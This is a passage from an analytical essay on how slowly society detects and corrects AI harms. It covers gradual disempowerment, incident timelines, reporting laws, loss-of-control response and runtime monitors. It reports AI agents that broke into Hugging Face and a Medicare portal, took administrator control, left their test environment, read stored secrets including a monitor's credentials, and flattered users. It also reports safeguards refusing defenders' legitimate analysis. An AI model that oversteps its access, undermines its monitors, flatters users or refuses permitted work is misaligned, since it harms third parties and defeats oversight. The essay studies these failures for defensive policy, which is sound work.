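6. If all these systems drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people have influence because institutions need them, and that this influence may matter more than voting. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Governments need taxes from citizens who work, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. They also need most people to obey the law willingly, because forcing everyone would be too expensive.

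A general strike shows how this influence could shrink. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on work. If everyone strikes for a month, it loses a twelfth of that, or 5% of its yearly revenue. If AI systems do most of the work and taxes on human labour bring in only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs the government about 0.4%. The government could then ignore the strikers, even though they would have the same right to strike.

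The closest existing comparison is rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments become more independent of the public and use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet in 2025 it had one of the three highest democracy scores in V-Dem's data. It was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway's example shows that a country with strong institutions can receive such income without decay, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government no longer needed its citizens' work.

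The most obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security would then depend on the government continuing to act in their interest. The government, meanwhile, would depend less on the people.

Institutional decay also weakens the means of correcting it. When a government harms people, they can normally vote it out, strike, protest or refuse to carry out its orders. AI could make strikes easy to ignore and protests easy to predict, and an automated police force would have no officers to refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians could depend on AI systems to draft laws that few people understand.

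The three scandals support this argument only in part. Human officials did notice that the Dutch repayments were too harsh, and a fully automated office might have had nobody to write the memo saying so. But these offices had many human staff, and the harm still went on for years. Human staff are evidently a weak safeguard when they have targets to meet and the victims have little influence. If officials had wanted to know about the pattern, an AI system that read every complaint might even have found it sooner.

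Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of how much influence people have already lost, including the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws, but they do not measure the loss themselves. Most of these indicators have the same problem as the inspectors' reports. For example, laws may become more complex because AI writes them or because the world needs more detailed rules. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful AI assistance from harmful displacement as an unsolved question.

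### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI describe a single event, such as a very capable system seizing control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy and study them separately from catastrophes.

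In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly reinforce one another. No single one destroys society, but together they make it less resilient, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require such a shock, because people could lose their influence while the economy kept growing and institutions kept operating.

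Accumulative harm makes other harms harder to correct. If a country's institutions weaken and respond more slowly, they can contain an outbreak only if they detect it while it is much smaller. An investigator who studied only the outbreak would blame the infection for a disaster that the country might have prevented with the institutions it had ten years earlier.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) makes the clearest published criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how they developed. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced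 systems exist, because people will act on what they expect AI to do. He calls such a break in social development a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses strikes, boycotts and regulation and asks whether people would notice and coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people might not, because companies and countries that restrict AI could lose to those that don't, and because companies can use the profits from AI to influence politics and public opinion.

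The two sides differ mainly over timing. Strikes and elections are powerful while institutions still need people, so early resistance could change the outcome. If people wait to resist until they have clearly lost influence, they may have too little left to succeed. Jedlička gives reasons to expect conflict, but it can start late, and the side that wants more human control can lose. The Dutch parents and British sub-postmasters resisted, and it took them years to win even with courts that could rule in their favour.

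### When the responders are the ones harmed

Premise 6 is that the AI system has not weakened the conditions for detecting and correcting harm. In the antibiotic resistance case, the planner could break this premise as a side effect, by cutting the laboratories' supply of reagents. When institutions decay, the harm itself is the loss of the people and institutions that would detect and stop it. A society that relies on the decaying institution to report its own decay therefore cannot have independence in the engineers' sense.

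A simple model shows why this matters. Let D be the share of its ability to correct mistakes that an institution has lost. Suppose the loss spreads at a rate g, for instance because experienced staff leave and nobody trains their successors, while the ability that remains repairs the damage at a rate c. Then

dD/dt = D × (g − c(1 − D))

The institution recovers if D is below 1 − g/c and keeps decaying above that threshold. If g is 10% a year and the repair rate c is 15%, the threshold is one third. An institution that has lost 20% of its ability at first recovers 0.4 percentage points a year, while one that has lost 40% at first loses another 0.4 points a year. Hardly anyone would notice changes this small, yet the first institution eventually recovers completely and the second loses all its ability. If AI adoption reduced the repair rate to 12%, the threshold would fall to one sixth, and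 the institution that had lost 20% would start to decay.

In the model, correction becomes impossible while most of the institution still works. The figures are invented, though, and real institutions can recover when a new government or a scandal brings in outsiders.

Response credit also goes out of date as institutions decay. In the earlier calculation, the medicine planner's risk was 11 in 10,000 for each 30-day period, assuming a 10% chance that the response to a delayed harm would fail. Suppose that chance grows by 5% a month, compounding, as the laboratories and the supply office lose staff. After two years it is about 32%, and the risk for each period has tripled to 33 in 10,000, an increase that renewing the 30-day proof would not reveal.

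A city can ask a water company to look for resistant bacteria that the city's laboratories miss. Finding an outside check on a whole country's courts, press and elections is much harder, because people use those institutions to check everything else. Observers abroad can help, as V-Dem's experts try to do, but they can only warn, and someone inside the country still needs the power to act.

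## Incidents caused by AI systems and the time taken to find them

Institutional decay has no clear beginning, so researchers can rarely measure how long people took to notice it. Incidents caused by AI systems are easier to date because AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, usually run on computers that log their actions. Investigators can often tell to the minute when an agent did something it should not have.

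| Case | What happened | First noticed | Others told | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 to 25 April 2025: OpenAI released a version of its chatbot model that flattered users | By 27 April, by users and OpenAI | Public: 27 to 29 April | OpenAI restored the previous version from 28 April |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026: models broke into three organisations | By 30 July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests |
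| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026: an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics site | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Agency: 10 September. Public: 24 September | The government plans to move the data and require incident reports |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026: OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems | 11 to 13 July, by Hugging Face | Public: 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face closed the flaws, and OpenAI shut down the test and the models |

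Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, and that a harmful software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Meta also disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September 2026, Google confirmed an incident from May.

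### The GPT-4o update

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, praised users' ideas whatever their merit and encouraged some people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a few expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests looked good, people in a small trial liked the update, and the company had no test for flattery.

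OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, users were complaining publicly and OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

Finding and removing the fault took less than a week, under nearly ideal conditions. The change was abrupt, and OpenAI knew its date. Very many people saw the fault in ordinary conversations, and the company could remove it by restoring an earlier model it still had. The quick fix did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

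### Hugging Face

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found intruders in the company's systems. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the intruders were AI agents it was testing for their ability to attack computers, and that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test.

Published accounts give different start dates for the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes a first stage in which the agents used other organisations' systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The accounts are consistent if the intrusion into Hugging Face is dated from 11 July.

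Hugging Face's detection date is less certain. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last action in the reconstruction was on 13 July, so that would put detection on about 11 July. On either account, Hugging Face took less than three days to detect the intrusion.

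It took longer to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face told the public and the police about the intrusion without knowing whose agents had carried it out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk, but the later written report is probably more reliable.) On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about something else the agents were doing, inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The companies could then see that they were investigating the same incident.

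OpenAI had received several warnings before the intrusion:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and took the server offline.
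- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

After the first warning, OpenAI had about 46 days to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Its software and staff detected signs of trouble several times, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors similarly recorded the bank's weaknesses but did not act forcefully on them.

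Once OpenAI took an alert seriously, it responded within hours. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with later alerts, so the tool was no longer fully independent of the agents it monitored. Shutting everything down took much longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family had stopped by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

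Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company itself. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days there. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's web version of the review, published under the same title (2026), gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning in May and the response on 19 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called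 for independent investigations of root causes, in which researchers could interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines when an Australian health institute refused it some data. The agent then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

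Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
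| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

Other accounts give slightly different days, mostly because of time zones. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June, which is correct in universal time, but it was already early on 19 June in Australia. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says that OpenAI detected the incident on 11 August, which is consistent with a note written no later than 12 August. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared on 23 September in universal time, which was the morning of 24 September in Sydney.

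OpenAI warned the agency about a security vulnerability that an OpenAI model had found and used, but it sent the warning to an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The warning then took nine days to reach the people responsible for coordinating a national response, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reasonably complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government, but his own officials added two weeks to the delay.

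The harm was small, and Information Age reports that the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor". The timing matters more for a safety guarantee. Suppose OpenAI had offered a 30-day guarantee on 19 June that its agents would not enter government systems without permission. The agent would have broken the guarantee on the first day. OpenAI could have renewed it in good faith thirty days later, because nobody had yet found the break-in.

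### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Users at least helped to expose the GPT-4o problem, although OpenAI was also monitoring the release. The Medicare case is the only one in which the developer clearly found the harm before any outsider did. The agency that ran the portal had noticed nothing for 83 days.

Hugging Face, an outside company, contributed even to that discovery. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face's software had missed the intrusion in July, OpenAI might have searched later or less thoroughly. But it might have searched anyway, because its own alert on 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face.

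Victims who work in computer security are better placed to notice an attack than most people affected by AI systems. Hugging Face used AI to separate unusual events from routine ones, and AI agents to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. By contrast, a patient with a resistant infection has no log showing which medicine order caused it.

The delays also had different causes. At Hugging Face, detection took less than three days, and publication took another three to five. It took nine days from the break-in to work out that OpenAI was responsible. In the Medicare case, detection took 54 of the 97 days. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed the first of its incidents three to four months after it happened, but the public dates do not show how much of that time the company spent finding it and how much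 reporting it.

### What disclosed incidents reveal about hidden ones

Lists of AI incidents can include only those that someone has found and made public. Surveys of fraud and outbreaks have the same limitation, but it is worse for AI agents because the incidents are so recent. If a break-in by an agent in April 2026 takes two years to find, it will not appear in any list until 2028.

A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose incidents have begun at a steady rate for T months, and every hidden incident has the same chance of coming to light each month, so that the average detection delay is m months. The share found so far is

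1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

If T is eight months and the true average delay, m, is two months, people have found about 75% of the incidents, with an average delay of 1.4 months among those found. If m is two years, they have found only 15%, but the average delay among those is still only 2.5 months. A handful of cases is too few to distinguish these two averages, so the delays in the table are compatible with people having found most of the incidents or very few of them.

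Companies also have less reason to disclose an incident that stays inside their own systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes this argument in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The paper calls the known cases possibly only "the tip of the iceberg" and quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. The employee's anonymous remark doesn't establish how many there were. Still, all the break-ins in the table reached someone else's computers, as one would expect if companies mostly disclose incidents that outsiders might discover.

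Searching old logs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Searchers look mainly for behaviour they already know about. OpenAI, for instance, says that hindsight from the Hugging Face case improved its ability to recognise similar actions in earlier runs. The number of runs also makes a broad search difficult. If software wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000, a billion runs produce 10,000 false alarms, and staff who can examine 100 a day need 100 days to check them. According to Infobae, Dave Orr, who heads safeguards at Anthropic, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar break-ins at Australian sites. This is useful evidence about that kind of incident at those sites, but weak evidence about other incidents.

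All these cases are also events that a computer can log. A time-limited guarantee leaves society to detect and correct delayed harms, which may result from many permitted actions, such as substituting one antibiotic for another. A reviewer could therefore read the medicine planner's entire log and find nothing forbidden.

### Reporting clocks

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents by a deadline. They differ in whom they cover and how much harm has to occur before a report is required.

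| Rule | Whom it covers | Deadline for the first report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the type of system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable general models that have signed it | 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and enforcement in August 2026 |
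| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

(The EU originally planned to apply its rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the later dates.)

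These reporting deadlines run from when an incident is found, not from when the harm begins, so a company that finds out after two years and reports the next day has met the deadline. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from the day a company becomes aware of a serious incident, and under the EU code from the day it learns that its model was involved. In California it runs from discovery, and in New York from when the company determines that an incident has occurred.

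The next table uses the Medicare dates to show how much time a deadline could have saved. It assumes that OpenAI would have used all the time allowed after 12 August, and that the government would still have needed 14 days to tell the public.

| Time allowed for the company's report | Days from break-in to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| No deadline (what happened) | 97 |
| 15 days | 83 |
| 5 days | 73 |
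| 3 days | 71 |
| None, with an immediate report | 68 |

Even an immediate report would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. A deadline helps when a company knows of an incident and is slow to report it, and 29 days is long enough to matter to an agency with an open flaw in its website. A deadline would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. OpenAI would have met any of these deadlines, even though it had been receiving warnings since May.

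A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can also discourage companies from looking, because a firm that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents, and have more to report, than one that searches carelessly. Lawmakers can partly offset this by requiring companies to check at fixed times. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Companies that sign the EU code also agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test their models. Duties like these can help companies find problems earlier, but only problems that the assessments cover.

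Many incidents would not count under the laws. SB 53 mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare break-in injured nobody, so it would probably not count. Delayed harms are difficult to connect to the system that caused them. In the city with the medicine planner, a 15-day reporting period could start only once epidemiologists had traced the resistance to the supply plan, ten months into the 24-month correction window.

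Australia may also set a deadline for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review of the Medicare case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, although reporting will become compulsory according to some headlines. The government did not release the review's findings, and Infobae notes that its announcement gave no deadlines or penalties. Ministers want to pass AI safety legislation in 2027. In the United States, a bill for an AI Incident Reporting Act has been before Congress since June 2026.

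OpenAI's own changes may shorten detection times sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Australian hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another incident of unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, reported by a company that wanted to show it had improved.

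### Gaps in preparedness

A report also needs a recipient who can use it, as the e-mail to Services Australia showed. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues found gaps in the US government's preparations to detect and respond to three AI emergencies: a system escaping human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Two years later, CNAS made a similar complaint about resources. The US centre that assesses advanced AI has a budget of about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million.

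*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. It reports that governments and companies had not agreed on the best warning signs, and that detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. It also reports that there was no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

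The Hugging Face case a year later fits this description well. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a test were doing something unexpected and had to decide whether it was serious enough to stop the test. A threshold agreed beforehand might have led them to stop it that day. It might also have led them to stop many harmless tests, and a company would need to know how often that would happen before judging whether the threshold was worth having.

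Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to a model that it could run on its own computers. Responders who rely on AI to keep up with attacks by AI systems need to check in advance that their models will work during an emergency.

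In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) examines what people should do once a system is out of control, a subject on which he found very little work. In his two-step response, responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as computers, networks and power. They then remove the threat before lifting the containment, because otherwise the same thing can happen again. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI, which took the compromised server offline on 5 July, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July with the agents' behaviour unchanged. The agents were back on the internet within a day.

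Gruetzemacher argues that the right way to contain an AI system depends on whether it is working against its overseers. If it is, he recommends that officials authorise steadily stronger measures one by one. If people have lost control for other reasons, such as many systems interacting too fast to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. In the most extreme case, containment could mean shutting down power supplies and accepting enormous harm to prevent a worse outcome. He therefore wants countries to protect food and medicine supplies beforehand, partly because officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that could kill people.

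His framework leaves out detection and the verification of alarms, although he calls both crucial. He argues that a response should still work when detection and verification work badly. This is plausible for a circuit breaker with a simple trigger, such as a fall in share prices. But he also counts gradual disempowerment among the accidental cases that circuit breakers should handle, and nobody has a comparable trigger for that. He also assumes that an accidental loss of control ends once responders break the links between the systems involved. That would have been true of the agents at Hugging Face, but not of the medicine planner, because resistant bacteria would keep spreading through the city's wards after the planner was switched off.

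## Proposals for faster detection and response

The city would finish responding to its resistant infections with only three months to spare. Some proposals would shorten the delays in detection and response, while others would make harms rarer or slower, so that people have longer to react.

### The case for adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing AI systems and changing the society they affect, which it calls adaptation. For example, if criminals might use AI to attack hospital computers, a government could threaten them with prosecution, help hospitals block attacks, and pay for backup systems that keep wards running when an attack succeeds.

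Their main argument is that controlling AI systems at the source gets harder as they become cheaper to build. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to repeat a cycle of three steps:

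1. Identify and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to complete this cycle. Road safety is a precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain summary of the paper, describes how seat belts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving helped road deaths begin to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing. But a road death is visible on the day it happens. Smoking, whose harm takes decades to appear, is closer to the resistant bacteria, and Bernardi and colleagues concede that society took decades to act even after people widely understood the danger. They also warn that some damage from AI could become permanent if it goes unchecked even for a while. For such a harm, society has to complete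 the whole cycle within the correction window.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should choose policies that help whatever happens. Their examples include early warning systems, duties to report harmful events and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition and the open release of models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

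Governments have done little of this so far. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest one reason is that resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies, they say, takes only an order from the president. Jackson (2026) appeals to the self-interest of governments and companies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, he argues that a country which copes well with AI accidents could overtake one that adopted AI sooner but loses more from its accidents. His argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, not data.

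The evidence that resilience measures work against harm from AI is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that many of these measures are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation, and its own examples come from older risks. It also warns that one weak link can undo preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work. Spending is small, too. Britain's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for projects that protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. (The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, but the pledge does not specify resilience's share.)

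### Adaptation buffers

Preparation is easier when people know what is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner points out that the most advanced AI models acquire a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that criminals or terrorists will soon have the ability, and ends when they have it.

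Suppose a country needs 18 months to secure its hospitals' computers against a new kind of attack, and freely available models trail the most advanced ones by four months. If the country starts when the first advanced model can carry out the attack, it finishes 14 months after freely available models can do the same. To be ready in time, it has to foresee the attack and start work 14 months before any model can carry it out.

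The main objection to relying on these buffers is that they may be shrinking. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The two figures measure different things, because the second includes models that people can use over the internet without owning special hardware. But a criminal needs only that easier kind of access.

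Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Companies can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast abilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps amateurs with biological work. Forecasting is probably the better reply to the objection, because it still helps when models spread quickly. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she does not claim that buffers protect against AI systems that escape human control. Buffers would not have helped with the medicine planner either, because its harm comes from ordinary use and nobody foresaw it.

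### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the British funder of Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, has also shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that block any action without a proof of safety. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

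AI has also improved faster than ARIA expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models would soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay a special team to develop. ARIA cancelled the planned team and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools.

ARIA has committed £59 million to the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. It now pays for mathematical languages that can describe many kinds of system, databases in which large numbers of AI agents can build and check proofs, and ways for people to inspect the assumptions behind those proofs. It also funds applications, beginning with cybersecurity, with drug supply chains still listed as a possible later one.

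Verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried a crew. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control use. Writing such proofs has historically been much harder for larger systems, and ARIA hopes that AI can write most of them.

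Software like this leaves less harm for people to detect and slows the harm that remains. For example, a computer worm might try internet addresses at random and double every hour. If verified software protects nine in ten of the vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects others a tenth as often, so the worm doubles only every ten hours. It then takes 100 hours instead of ten to infect its first thousand machines, and a response that takes 24 hours would come well before that point instead of long after it.

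This helps only with harms that a specification can rule out. A verified ordering system, for example, would order exactly the antibiotics that the planner chose. If no gatekeeper examines powerful AI systems before they act, more of society's protection depends on what people do afterwards.

### Checking the model against the world

A guarantee about an AI system holds only to the extent that its underlying world model matches reality, so operators need to know when the two diverge. ARIA plans to develop software to detect this, as an additional layer of defence.

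*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from the verified model. The monitor starts from the last measurements, works out what the model allows to happen next, and compares this with the new measurements. Suppose a warehouse held 10,000 packs of a drug yesterday and has received no delivery since. Under a model in which hospitals use 400 to 600 packs a day, the warehouse should now hold between 9,400 and 9,600. A count of 9,000 means that something outside the model has happened.

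Most models of a city give probabilities instead of firm limits, so a monitor has to collect evidence over time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model is correct, with a guarantee about the alarms that holds however long the monitoring runs. In a simple test of this kind, the planner's model predicts that 5% of deliveries will be late, and the operators want to know if the true rate is 10%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. A late delivery doubles the score, because it is twice as likely at the higher rate, and an on-time one multiplies it by about 0.95. If the model is correct, the chance that the score will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. If 10% of deliveries are late from the start, the score reaches 100 after roughly 230 deliveries.

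Unlike CUSUM, this test limits false alarms over the whole run, but it detects later changes more slowly. After 1,000 normal deliveries, the score is so low that if the rate then rises to 10%, the test takes more than 1,000 further deliveries to raise an alarm.

A model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so a monitor that runs for long enough will reject it. Researchers can avoid this by proving the guarantee for a range of models, such as those with late-delivery rates from 3% to 8%. An alarm then means that real conditions fall outside the range the proof covers.

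Even so, a strict check can trigger too often. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), researchers applied verified safeguards to a neural network that drove a simulated car. The simulation differed so much from their model that a strict check would have switched off one safeguard in most situations. They relaxed the check so that it tested only whether the car was still in a state that the proof counted as safe. This was sensible, but the relaxed check no longer tests whether the model describes how the car moves.

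An alarm alone gives operators limited information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that a small prediction error does not prove safety and that the cause of a large one cannot be identified from the error alone. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors also report only whether something has broken a rule, not a new estimate of the probability of failure. After an alarm, operators would need that estimate to decide whether to keep the planner running.

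Their options after the alarm depend on how far the action has gone. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that a backup controller can recover if the bad decision has had no permanent physical effect, for example because the system discards a command before it reaches the motors. The city can likewise cancel an order it has not yet sent, but it can't undo the effect of antibiotics that patients have already taken.

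### Responses authorised in advance

A good alarm is of little use if officials then spend months deciding what to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends that developers decide several things for each assumption they monitor. The city could do the same for resistance.

| What to settle beforehand | The city's rule |
|---|---|
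| Assumption | Resistant infections remain at their normal level |
| Signal | Weekly count of resistant cultures from all hospitals |
| Threshold | The CUSUM total reaches its alarm level |
| Response and deadline | Within three days, order the manufacturer to restart the narrow-spectrum drug |
| Authority | The health authority, which can cancel the order later |

At present, the city spends two months tracing the cause and one month deciding before the manufacturer begins its four months of preparation. Under the new rule, a manufacturer contracted for this work starts preparing at once, while the epidemiologists investigate. This cuts the total from 21 months to 18 and doubles the margin to six months without requiring any laboratory to work faster.

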